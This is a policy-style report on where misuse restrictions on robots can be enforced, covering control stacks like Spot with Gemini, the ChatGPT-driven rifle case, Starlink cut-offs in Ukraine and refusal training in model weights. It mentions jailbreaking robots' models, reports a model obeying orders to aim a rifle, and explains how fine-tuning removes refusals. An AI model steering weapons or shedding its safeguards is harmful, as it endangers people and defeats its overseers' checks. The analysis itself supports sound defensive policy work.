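# Where Misuse Restrictions on Robots Can Be Enforced

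## How a robot is controlled, and how to test a restriction on its use

A misuse restriction on a robot is a rule about what people may use the robot for, together with the means of enforcing it, such as a filter in an online service, a lock in the robot's software, or a licence that a seller must obtain before export. An enforcement point is a place in the robot, its services or its supply chain where a person or software can check whether a use is allowed and refuse it if not.

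Safety rules for robots are decades old, and most of them deal with machines hitting people. Restrictions on what a robot may be used for are a newer concern, and they became practical when robots started to take instructions in ordinary language. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embodied AI" for systems that learn, reason and act in the physical world. An industrial arm repeats the motion that an engineer programmed, but what a general-purpose walking robot does depends on its software and its owner, and its maker cannot foresee most of it.

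A command changes form several times as it passes down through a robot, so whether a restriction can hold depends a good deal on how the command travels.

### From an instruction to a motor

Suppose the owner of a four-legged guard robot tells it to "patrol this yard". The command passes through an online service, an AI model, an on-robot computer (the processor module inside the robot, which can also run a model offline), firmware (software stored in a device that controls its hardware directly), motor drives (the electronics that set each motor's speed and force) and actuators (the motor, gearing and sensors that move a joint). Published accounts of several real robots together show what happens at each step.

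The speech often goes first to a large model on a developer's servers, such as Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call it "a high-level brain for robots." It takes in streaming video, audio and text, plans the steps of a task, and hands the movement to a lower-level model or to the robot's own programming interface. In their demonstration, it uses Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

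Boston Dynamics' *Tools for your to do list with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how the model passed commands to Spot in an earlier demonstration. The engineers gave the model a few "tools", small scripts that turn its output into calls to Spot's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that outside software may send to the robot. The tools could move Spot between locations, take pictures, identify objects, grasp them and put them down. The model chose which tools to call and in what order, and Spot's own software worked out how to walk and grip. The model could not command anything outside the API. The model and its tools would turn "Patrol this yard" into a list of places to go and pictures to take, without the reason for going.

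*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich, most clearly shows the next stage of control, on the robot itself. A quadruped travelled down a 10.1 km trail near Zermatt, walking without human help for 96.7% of the time. Every 10 seconds it sent camera images and a text prompt to a commercial cloud model. The model returned labels such as path, grass or lake, each with numbers between 0 and 1 for risk, whether a foot could rest there, and how desirable the route was. A smaller network on the robot matched the labels to pixels six times a second. Each pixel's risk is the average of the labels' risks, weighted by how strongly the network matches the pixel to each label. If path has risk 0.1 and grass 0.5, a pixel that the network rates 80% path and 20% grass has a risk of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5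 = 0.18.

After that, the robot works with a map of heights and scores. Ten times a second, one trained controller converts the map and the next waypoint into a speed and a turning rate. Another converts those into commands for the joints, typically 50 to 100 times a second.

A test with a construction sign shows how much information is lost between the cloud model and the controllers below it. The sign directed walkers to keep off the path. The model marked the gravel as high risk and the grass as preferred, and the robot detoured over the grass. The controllers received only the new numbers, not the sign's wording. If the model had assigned the same numbers because of a flood, the legs would have moved the same way.

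At the bottom there is a formula. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* lets approved developers send each joint a desired position, velocity and load (here, a torque), between 100 and 333 times a second. The robot combines them into one torque, which the firmware then tracks:

torque = k₁ × (desired position − measured position) + k₂ × (desired velocity − measured velocity) + desired load

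The constants k₁ and k₂ set how hard the joint corrects an error. For illustration, let k₁ be 200 newton-metres per radian and k₂ be 2 newton-metre-seconds per radian. A joint that is 0.05 radians short of its target, moves 0.5 radians per second too slowly and has a desired load of 3 newton-metres gets a torque of 10 + 1 + 3 = 14 newton-metres. The motor drive supplies the current for that torque, and the actuator turns the leg.

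The readings that come back from the joints are just as basic. A sample reading for the front left hip in Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* gives a position (0.21), a velocity (0.004), an acceleration (2.1) and a load (−1.86). Those four numbers don't show whether the robot was on patrol, making a delivery or chasing someone. This layer does reject some commands, based on limits on angle, force, speed or time. The robot caps positions and loads at its physical limits, every command has an expiry time, and a developer can set a joint speed above which the robot goes into a safe state.

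Other designs divide the control stack at different points. In *NaVILA* (2024), the model outputs a phrase such as "turn right 30 degrees", which a separate walking controller carries out. *Visual Embodied Brain* (2025) describes a Unitree Go2, a small Chinese-made quadruped, that does all its processing on board except running the large model. A vision-language-action model outputs robot movements directly from camera images and an instruction, so the same component receives the purpose and produces the motion. That would make the model a better place to check a rule, since the firmware still receives only numbers. However, Miki and colleagues note that walking requires such high command rates that large models are hard to run on board for it.

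So the layers at the top of the stack, furthest from the motors, have the most information about what a robot is being used for, while the layers that can most reliably stop a leg from moving have almost none.

### Who can change each layer after the sale

Four parties may be able to alter a robot after it leaves the factory: the model developer, the robot maker, the integrator (a company that adapts the robot to a customer's site and adds software or equipment) and the owner.

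| Layer | What "patrol this yard" has become | Who can change the layer after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Online service with a hosted model | Words, images and a plan | The model developer, at any time; the integrator or owner can move to another service |
| Model stored on the robot | Words, images and a plan | Whoever holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model |
| On-robot computer | A map, waypoints, a speed and a turning rate | The robot maker through updates; the integrator and owner through their own programs |
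| Firmware | Desired joint positions, speeds and loads | The robot maker; others if the device accepts their version |
| Motor drive | Torque and current | The drive's manufacturer or the robot maker; whoever can replace the part |
| Actuator | Force at the joint | Whoever has the robot and suitable tools |

The model developer has continuous control over the top layer for as long as the robot depends on the developer's service. Boston Dynamics tells customers of its Gemini-based inspection product that model improvements arrive automatically "behind the scenes", and a new refusal could arrive the same way. Miki and colleagues list dependence on such a service as a drawback of their own system. They expect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to remove that dependence once the models are good enough to run on board.

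Integrators and owners have the most freedom at the middle level of control. According to Boston Dynamics' *Concepts*, a program that controls Spot can run on a tablet, a laptop, a cloud server or a device on the robot's back, as long as it has a network connection to the robot. Makers differ in how they handle the lower level, where programs control individual joints. Boston Dynamics requires a special licence for joint-level control, so it decides which robots get that access. Rainbow Robotics' *RBQ API Overview* describes both joint-level and high-level commands for its quadruped, with a rule that only one program at a time may own a joint. This rule makes it safe to run several programs at once, but it doesn't restrict what they are used for.

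### Keeping strangers out, and holding the owner to a rule

Most of the security built into robots protects the owner. Spot's handling of payloads, the devices people attach to the robot, is typical. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Software Interface* explains that a payload that registers itself must present a unique identifier and a secret, and that an operator with administrator rights must then accept it on the robot's console. The payload can then request a limited access token, valid for 12 hours. The stated aim is to keep malicious payloads from using the authorisation. This is sensible protection against strangers, but it doesn't restrict the owner, who normally appoints the administrator.

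The two problems are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary and sometimes equipment. Signed firmware, which a device accepts only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature, shuts out both a hijacker and an owner who wants different firmware. If the owner held the signing key, the same mechanism would stop only the hijacker. A hijacker and an owner can also both use jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. *Embodied AI* (2025), the preprint of a position paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues, cites research showing that commercially available robots inherit this weakness from their language models.

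An owner has physical possession of the robot, its passwords, and as much time as they like, while a hijacker has to get in from outside, perhaps briefly and without ever touching the machine. Showing that a robot resists remote attack is therefore weak evidence that a restriction on its owner will last.

The two aims can conflict. A permanent network link would help a maker enforce rules on robots it has already sold. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for the safety of physical AI, point out that permanent links for control and updates create security risks and serious privacy concerns. They add that without such links, shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may mean sending people to every warehouse, hospital and home that has one of the robots.

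### A test case: no weapons on a legged robot

One example of a restriction is that a legged robot may not carry or aim a weapon. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reports that US lawmakers were asking the military to examine the threat from Chinese robot dogs with rifles. On 12 November 2026, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador published footage of four-legged robots with guns on their backs moving alongside Salvadoran soldiers in Port-au-Prince. *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the video does not show the robots firing, and that officials have not disclosed who made them or how soldiers control them. When El Salvador unveiled its robot unit in September, it presented the machines as equipment for detecting illicit substances.

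*Perros robóticos con fusiles* (Alvy, 2026), by a Spanish technology blogger, identifies the robots as Unitree Go2s, a commercial model that sells for roughly $1,600 to $4,500. It also notes that Unitree had signed a public letter against arming general-purpose robots. Officials have not confirmed the identification. If it is right, a cheap commercial robot was used in war against its maker's stated wishes.

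Of the layers that control a robot, the AI model has the best chance of detecting misuse, since it receives both the instruction and the pictures. Some instructions would reveal the purpose, but many would not. "Keep facing the person at the gate" is an ordinary request to a guard robot with a camera, and the words are the same if the robot carries a gun. Alt and colleagues make the general point that one instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the scene. The pictures help only if they show the weapon. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists five cameras that together cover 360 degrees, but they sit around the body and face outward, so a load on top of the robot may never appear in the frame. A model can act on what it does receive. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear.

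The on-robot computer has a different kind of evidence, data about what the robot is carrying. To walk properly, Spot needs the load's mass, centre of mass and moments of inertia, which describe how the mass is spread out. Boston Dynamics gives the entry for one of its own computing modules as an example: 3.11 kg, with the centre of mass about 16 cm behind the body's reference point and 7 cm above it. Spot can also work out the mass and position of a new payload by moving around, using a service documented in DroneDeploy's *Payloads*. In principle, then, software could detect that a robot is carrying something, but it could not tell from these figures whether the load was a weapon or a camera mast of the same weight and shape.

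A load that exchanges no data with the robot is not suspicious in itself. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Developer Guide* supports inert payloads that use neither the robot's ports nor its network. The limits on payloads concern balance and clearance. *Configuration Requirements* sets a total limit of 14 kg, while the specifications page gives a recommended maximum of 20.43 kg. *Configuration Requirements* also warns that a top-heavy robot may be unable to right itself after a fall.

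Firmware and motor drives have the least information for detecting misuse. A heavier load requires more torque in the robot's legs, whatever the load is. Recoil would presumably register as a sudden push, but so would a kick or a stumble, and the reading would come after the shot. Aiming is even harder to detect, because turning a gun towards someone can take exactly the same joint movements as turning a camera towards them.

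A seller or customs officer has no data from the robot's sensors but does have the customer's name. If the customer is an army, that tells them something about the robot's likely use that joint readings can't.

### What existing policy leaves open

Someone still has to write such a rule and make it binding. Perlo and colleagues examined how policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom cover the risks of embodied AI. They found the firmest coverage for physical and informational risks, much of it in rules for self-driving cars, drones and conventional machinery. They found very little coverage of economic and social effects, and several gaps even on physical safety.

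One is certification. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 comes closest to a limit on use, providing that a machine "shall not...perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This works for a machine with a narrow job, but the task and space of a robot that can enter homes, shops and schools are much harder to define. The paper finds that no process yet exists to certify such a robot, and calls it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which today test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to take on the work.

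In 2025, the paper found few safety benchmarks for embodied AI and no law requiring them. Developers have since added some of their own. Google, for example, introduced one alongside Gemini Robotics ER 2 that tests whether a model enforces safety constraints while directing a robot. Developers can still choose whether to publish such tests.

The gap most relevant to misuse is monitoring after deployment. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. The Machinery Regulation also says it must be possible "at all times to correct the machinery". Perlo and colleagues ask what that means for an autonomous robot. The user, the government or a private overseer could make the correction, either by intervening in real time or by sending a new model over the air. Liability is also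 unsettled. When a robot injures someone, the fault might lie with the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the original manufacturer.

Their proposals include mandatory safety certification before deployment, a published "model card" stating what each system is designed to do, and, if policymakers want it, a legal duty to keep the robot within that stated domain. They suggest remote identification could help, as it does for drones, which in the United States must broadcast their identity and position.

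This would only partly enforce the weapons rule, because certification examines the robot that the maker sells, and an armed robot is usually one that somebody altered later. A duty to stay within a stated domain would make the alteration unlawful, but someone would still have to detect it. The paper also mostly excludes military uses and leaves China, where much of the production is, to later work. Rules are appearing there. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, cites a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, released in Beijing in February 2026.

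### Three kinds of user and five questions

A restriction that stops one kind of user may not slow another, so it helps to distinguish three. A careless user breaks a rule through ignorance or haste and makes no effort to defeat a safeguard. For example, someone might mount a gun on a robot for a video without knowing that a rule forbids it. A determined individual intends to misuse a robot they already have and will spend some time and money doing so. An organised group is a company, criminal group or state that can pay specialists and buy through intermediaries. El Salvador's army belongs in this last category because of its resources, which implies no judgment of its mission in Haiti.

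With the user in mind, five questions test any enforcement point.

1. Does the enforcer keep control after the sale? A developer that hosts a model can refuse a customer tomorrow. A developer that has released the weights cannot. Boston Dynamics' licence for joint control sits somewhere in between, since the company decides once, robot by robot, and the robot then leaves its hands.

2. Can this layer tell misuse from ordinary use? Where it cannot, the enforcer has to allow both or block both. A payload limit of 3 kg would keep some weapons off Spot, and it would also rule out Boston Dynamics' own 3.11 kg computing module.

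3. What does removal cost, and does one removal serve everyone? Suppose the first removal costs F and each repeat costs c. Across n robots the average is roughly F/n + c. If the restriction is software and others can copy the altered version, c is close to zero, and a removal that cost $100,000 to develop comes to $100 each over a thousand robots. If someone must instead fit a $500 part to every machine, the average never falls below $500. A high price for the first removal is therefore weak evidence on its own.

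4. Are there substitutes without the restriction? Miki and colleagues found open-weight models already highly competitive at classifying terrain, though still behind the leading commercial models at connecting the text of a sign to the object it refers to. For that first task, a refusal by a commercial service would cost a user little. The same question applies to whole robots and to parts, and it matters most for organised groups, which can shop around.

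5. Will the enforcer keep enforcing? Restrictions cost money and annoy customers. Perlo and colleagues allow that a reputation for safety might become a selling point, as privacy has for Apple, but they expect the incentive to ship products quickly to push companies towards less oversight. Technical strength is no help if the enforcer loses interest. Drone geofencing, software that warns of or blocks flight inside mapped areas, works only while somebody maintains the maps and leaves the block switched on.

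## Cloud services and network connections

A robot may rely on computers that its owner doesn't control. A hosted model that turns "patrol this yard" into a plan runs on one company's servers, and the satellite or mobile link that carries a drone's video to its pilot runs through another company's network. Either company can refuse to serve a particular customer, and both do so in much the same way.

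To open an account, the customer accepts a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses, and supplies payment details and sometimes proof of identity. The customer then receives a key, a secret string that the robot's software attaches to each request. The provider looks for breaches using automated filters, staff who review what the filters flag, and tips from outside. When it finds a breach, it can warn the customer, slow the service, or cancel the key so that the next request fails.

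Hosted services run on the provider's own machines, so the provider can change a rule after the sale without anyone touching the robot. A rule in the firmware, or in a model stored on the robot, changes only when the robot installs a new version. A hosted service applies its current rules to each request, even from robots that left the factory years ago. A US rule on remote access to advanced chips also applies at this layer.

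A model host receives the words and pictures sent to its model, so it can at least try to enforce a ban on weapons. A network operator mostly sees which device is connecting, where it is, how fast it is moving and how much data it sends. Its rules have to use those facts as proxies for purpose.

Even a host that reads everything has trouble identifying rare misuse. Suppose ten of a host's million customers are building weapons, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags nine weapon builders and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Either someone has to check the flags by hand, or the host has to cut off many innocent customers.

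An account also doesn't always identify one user. If an integrator builds a product on a hosted model, the host may see only one account for thousands of robots and need the integrator's help to find the robot that someone is misusing.

### A rifle that took spoken orders

In January 2025, a video spread on Reddit and other sites showing an engineer, known online as STS 3D, giving spoken orders to a rifle on a motorised mount. The engineer announced an attack from the front left and front right and told "ChatGPT" to respond. The rifle swung round and fired what appeared to be blanks at the nearby walls. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that the device used OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets outside software hold a spoken conversation with OpenAI's model.

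The order was clearly forbidden, but in the video the model complied. Whatever safety training the model had did not prevent this, and OpenAI acted against the customer instead. When the magazine Futurism asked about the rifle, OpenAI replied that it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and had already told the developer to stop. Its spokesperson said the policies forbid customers to make or operate weapons with its services, or to hand them control of certain systems that could put people in danger.

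It is less clear how OpenAI found out. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the company had viewed the video. OpenAI's statement shows only that it acted before Futurism's enquiry, and by then the video was already spreading on social media. The case is therefore weak evidence that monitoring would catch a customer who posts nothing.

OpenAI's statement to Futurism mentions only an instruction to stop, while The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reports that the company also revoked the developer's access to the API. Without access, the developer would lose the part that understood speech and decided what the rifle should do, but would still have the rifle, the motors and any software of their own. Gizmodo pointed out that plenty of open-source models could do what OpenAI's did. A warning from the provider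 may well stop a careless user, but a determined one would have to replace a convenient component.

OpenAI had also changed the rule. Tangermann notes that it had removed wording that restricted military uses the year before, and that it had announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril a month before the rifle story. Gizmodo describes the partnership's aim as defending against drone attacks. The ban on weapons therefore applied to a hobbyist while the company worked with a defence contractor. That distinction may be reasonable, but the provider decides where to draw it and can change it at any time.

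### Starlink: a speed limit, then a register

Customers connect to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, through an antenna called a terminal. A pilot can steer a drone fitted with a terminal and see through its camera from far beyond the range of a direct radio link, because the commands and video travel through SpaceX's network.

SpaceX did not sell Starlink in Russia, and in February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the network's use for controlling attack drones (Kuragina, *Tethered to Starlink*, 2026). But Russian forces were using terminals at fixed positions by the end of 2023 (Khimich, *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, 2026).

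The sales ban failed because Russian buyers imported terminals through third countries, where other people held the accounts. Nordsint (2026) found that those accounts were often in Europe. To SpaceX, such a terminal would have looked like a paying European customer's equipment in a war zone. Many Ukrainian terminals probably looked the same. The Insider's *No connection* puts the number of terminals in Ukraine at about 200,000, only half of which came through official channels. If SpaceX had blocked every terminal near the front, it would have cut off the Ukrainian army as well.

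The problem became urgent when Russia began putting Starlink terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War, in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), dates the first terminals on Russia's cheap Molniya drones to November and December 2025. The larger BM-35 followed in mid-January. With a live satellite link, pilots could chase moving vehicles up to 100 km behind the front, and jamming did little to stop them. On 26 January, a BM-35 circled over Kyiv for hours. DroneXL (2026) reported that it flew so low that government officials on a seventh floor watched it pass beneath them. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then took evidence of the Russian drones to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive.

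The speed limit came first, and by 31 January Starlink terminals in Ukraine were losing their signal above 90 km/h. The Insider and *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) both give that figure, though 75 km/h also circulated. Either limit is well below the speed of the BM-35, which flies at 150 to 200 km/h according to a Russian blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War. On 1 February, Musk wrote that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to "have worked".

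A network can easily apply a speed limit because it can calculate how fast a terminal is moving without knowing who owns it. The limit doesn't affect a terminal in a dugout, on a ground robot or on a slow drone, and it also blocks lawful users who need to move fast.

From 2 February, a terminal anywhere in Ukraine could work only if its identifiers were on an approved register, which Ukraine compiles and SpaceX applies in its network. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the details owners had to provide as the kit number on the box, the terminal's own identifier and the account number, where available. Soldiers registered through military systems and firms through the government's Diia portal. Civilians had to bring an identity document and a taxpayer number to a service centre, along with the terminals themselves if they had more than one. The ministry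 kept a low-speed limit even for approved terminals, as an extra precaution.

Each measure covered cases the other missed. The register could block a stationary terminal in a dugout, which the speed limit didn't affect. If a Russian unit got a terminal onto the register anyway, the speed limit still made it poorly suited to guiding a fast drone.

### What the cut-off did

Russian troops reported mass Starlink outages on 5 February. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) quotes Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, as saying that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that there were fewer attacks in some areas. Beskrestnov also acknowledged that Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals in time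 lost service too.

The General Staff's figures don't show much either way. It recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But The Insider notes that the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually bad and the following week was close to normal. The drop also began three days before the mass outages.

Ukraine then made its fastest advance since the summer of 2023. One calculation puts the gain at more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, and a more conservative one puts it at 49 square kilometres on part of the front. NATO officials credited the Starlink cut-off. The Insider acknowledges that Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area, which would help explain an advance whether or not Starlink had been cut off.

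Russian complaints are better evidence because the people making them had reason to understate the damage. The pro-war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over the front had returned to its 2022 level. Another military blogger reported that most command posts had lost their video feeds. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the cut-off had not affected drone units, but other pro-war bloggers ridiculed the claim.

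The effect on long-range drones seems the best supported. The Insider found that Rubikon, Russia's main drone unit, had published no video of a strike deep behind Ukrainian lines since the start of February. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Rubikon kept posting strikes but stopped giving their locations after 4 February. In both accounts, Rubikon stopped publicising how far it could strike. The institute expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate some of what it had lost. For ordinary communications, Kolomychenko predicted "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems", since Russian troops still had radio and cable.

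### How Russian forces adapted

Russian forces adapted partly by evading the register and partly by doing without Starlink. In February, Russian units began looking for Ukrainians who would register terminals in their own names for money, and one Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 cases in which this had worked. Ukrainian hackers offered fake registrations, which let them collect the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and identify 31 Ukrainians willing to be paid to register terminals.

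The trade in supposedly approved Starlink terminals was still going in April, but RBC-Ukraine's *Russia continues to use Starlink on the front despite restrictions, media say* (2026) cites a Russian serviceman who said that only a few of those his side had bought worked. Russian forces had also recovered at least one approved terminal from a captured Ukrainian drone and flown it on one of their own. Beskrestnov urged Ukrainian units to report lost terminals so they could be deactivated.

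The biggest known breach came to light in July. Ukraine's security service said it had arrested a man in Dnipro who had got more than 1,000 terminals approved for Russia under other people's names, according to the Ukrainian news story *СБУ викрила масштабну схему активації Starlink для росіян* (Алєксєєв, 2026). That is a lot compared with the roughly 2,500 the hackers had located in February. In October, the service detained an 18-year-old in Kyiv for allegedly trying to register another 148. Some of these were already in the names of relatives and acquaintances, according to *Реєстрував Starlink для росіян на родичів і знайомих* (Шподарева, 2026).

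Khimich takes the July case as proof that an operator cannot reliably keep hostile users off a service that civilians can freely buy and use on a mass scale. The operator must therefore either restrict civilians or accept some abuse. This argument looks right about complete exclusion, but it understates what the register achieved. Once investigators found the Dnipro scheme, they had all of its terminals blocked, regardless of location. A buyer who has paid for a false registration can lose it at any moment and must then pay again. Few other enforcement points let the enforcer correct a failure afterward.

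The substitutes took longer to appear. Troops went back to radios and field telephones and laid fibre-optic cable. They also bought access to Russia's Yamal satellites, whose users complained of bulky dishes, high prices and connections that dropped in wind or snow. Russia's Shahed long-range attack drones could relay signals to one another through a mesh network. The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* reported that Rassvet, Russia's planned answer to Starlink, had 16 satellites built but none in service at the time. By November, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

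The cut-off delayed an organised group with its own space industry by some months, giving its opponents time that mattered in a war. Someone without a state's backing can't launch satellites and would have to use whatever networks will sell to them.

### The same limit, used against Ukraine

Ukraine's own fast drones kept flying through all this because many of their terminals had access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under government contracts. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how that exemption ended. On the morning of 14 October, Ukrainian drones began losing their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again. Nobody had warned the pilots, and one unit of Ukraine's drone forces told reporters it had to keep testing how fast it could fly.

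Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit is up to the military or the president. At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian oil refineries.

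Kuragina cites Oko Gora, a project that counts strikes from public sources, which recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the average for the previous month. This is only one project's count for one day, but it is consistent with the account of the commander who said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

SpaceX's network returned to normal on 24 October, but on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a limit of 161 km/h was back along the entire front line and in occupied territory. *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Ukrainian interceptors could no longer fly fast enough to bring down Russia's jet-powered drones. Two weeks later, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cited an unnamed military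 source who said the limit applied only over land that Russia occupies. Another unnamed military source said it had led to heavy drone losses and cancelled missions.

The October shutdown that affected Ukraine's pilots used much the same tool that had grounded Russian drones in February, and it worked just as well on a lawful user. According to The Insider, Musk had also personally ordered a shutdown during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022, reportedly because he feared a Russian nuclear response. Anyone who proposes a misuse restriction at this layer should assume that the provider, or the government it answers to, can later use the same switch for another purpose. A contract or a law could require notice, reasons and a right of appeal, but no such safeguard seems to have protected the pilots in October.

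Cutting off service also makes later cutoffs less effective, because customers who have been cut off, or have seen it happen to others, have a reason to buy machines that don't need the provider. Kuragina writes that an independent satellite network would take Ukraine years to build, and that the country's most realistic option is to combine several communication channels with drones that can fly themselves.

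### Robots that run their models on board

Robots that can work without a network connection already exist, and some of the best-known robot models of 2025 and 2026 are built for them. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device in June 2025 as a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot itself and needs no data network. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced in February 2025 that its Helix model runs entirely on processors inside the robot. One part of Helix, with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a much smaller part turns the result into upper-body movements 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T series, which began in March 2025, consists of open-weight models with two to three billion parameters, small enough to run on the processor modules NVIDIA sells for robots.

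Speed is one reason for this design. At 200 commands a second, there are only 5 milliseconds for each command, and a round trip to a distant server can easily take 50. A robot that had to wait for the network before each movement would be clumsy. Reliability is another reason, because a robot that freezes whenever the Wi-Fi drops is of little use in places with poor connections, such as a basement or a farm.

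Running a model locally doesn't give every robot owner the same freedom. Figure makes both the robot and the model, so a customer in a dispute with Figure may lose updates and support even though the robot can still move. Google first offered its on-device model to selected testers, so it could decide who was allowed to download it. NVIDIA doesn't screen people before they download GR00T, and it has no account to suspend.

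The network still matters for the most complex processing, such as the planning that Google's hosted model did for Spot or the terrain labelling on Miki and colleagues' hike. Remote operation, software updates and fleet coordination also need a connection. If a provider cuts off a robot that depends on a hosted planner, the robot can no longer plan complicated jobs, but it can usually still walk, turn and grip. Those abilities may be enough for an owner with simple aims, and downloadable models can replace some of the lost planning ability.

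A rule at the online layer is strongest for tasks that need a large hosted model or a long-distance link, and weakest for short, simple tasks close to the operator. Some of the most worrying uses are short and simple. For example, a robot can keep a gun pointed at a gate without a planner.

### Switching a robot off from a distance

A maker could build robots that it can disable remotely, either by sending a stop command or by making the robot's permission to run expire. A stop command works only if the robot is online to receive it, so an owner who expects one can keep the robot disconnected. If permission expires, the robot has to renew it over the network, and it stops if it stays offline too long. Spot's 12-hour payload tokens apply the same idea.

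Shortening the time before a permission expires limits misuse by someone who disconnects the robot, but it also makes lawful robots stop sooner in an outage. If a robot must renew every 24 hours, someone who disconnects it just after a renewal can misuse it for up to 24 hours. With the same permission, a storm that takes out the network for three days leaves every lawful robot in the area idle for at least two of them. With a one-hour permission, the misuser gets an hour at most, but any outage longer than an hour stops every robot it affects. Outages happen even on good networks. The Insider mentions technical failures at Starlink that disrupted Ukrainian operations in the summer of 2025.

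How a robot should stop depends on what it is doing. A warehouse robot can halt where it stands, but a drone has to land somewhere, and a care robot that is lifting a patient has to put the patient down first. The robot's own software must both check the permission and handle the stop, so the scheme works only as long as the owner can't change that software.

A model host can enforce a rule about what a robot is used for only if it, or its filters, can examine what the robot sees and hears, which for a household robot means surveillance inside someone's home. The host could keep the data briefly or not at all, but then it would find it harder to spot a pattern that builds up over weeks or to check a complaint. The Starlink measures needed only an identifier, a position and a speed, plus a government file linking terminals to people, so SpaceX could ground a drone without looking at anyone's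 video. But the rule was crude, because a speed limit applies equally to a drone carrying blood to a hospital and one carrying a bomb.

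## Restrictions trained into model weights

Nobody can cut off access to a model stored on a robot by suspending an account, so any restriction has to be in the weights before the owner gets them and has to survive whatever the owner does to them afterwards.

### What a developer can do before releasing weights

Developers usually restrict a language model by training it to refuse harmful requests. The model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. After the main training, the developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, until the opening words of a refusal become the most likely start to its reply. The model still has the knowledge to comply. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data) usually adds only a thin "wrapper"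 over abilities the model already has. A little more training can then bring those abilities back.

A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge after the main training, which researchers call unlearning. One technique, circuit breaking, changes a model's activations, the lists of thousands of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The training keeps the activations for harmless text as they were and pushes those for harmful text towards being at right angles to the old ones. Two lists are at right angles if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. If the old activations were just (3, 4), the new ones might be (4, −3), because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Researchers hope that the rest of the model can then no longer extract anything useful about the harmful subject.

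In data filtering, the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training starts, so the model never learns it. The developer has to choose the subjects before the most expensive stage of the work, and correcting a bad choice may mean training the model again.

### Why nobody can recall a released copy

People can copy model weights like any other file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that once the public can download a model, nobody can withdraw all the copies. They consider removal from hosting sites such as Hugging Face a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded again. A developer who later corrects a flaw can only publish a new version, and anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it.

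Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe releasing a model's weights as irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, wrote the framework together. They add that the developer can't see how people use a released model, and so can't detect misuse or trace it to anyone. One person who removes the safeguards can also share the altered copy, so many others can get a model without safeguards with almost no extra work.

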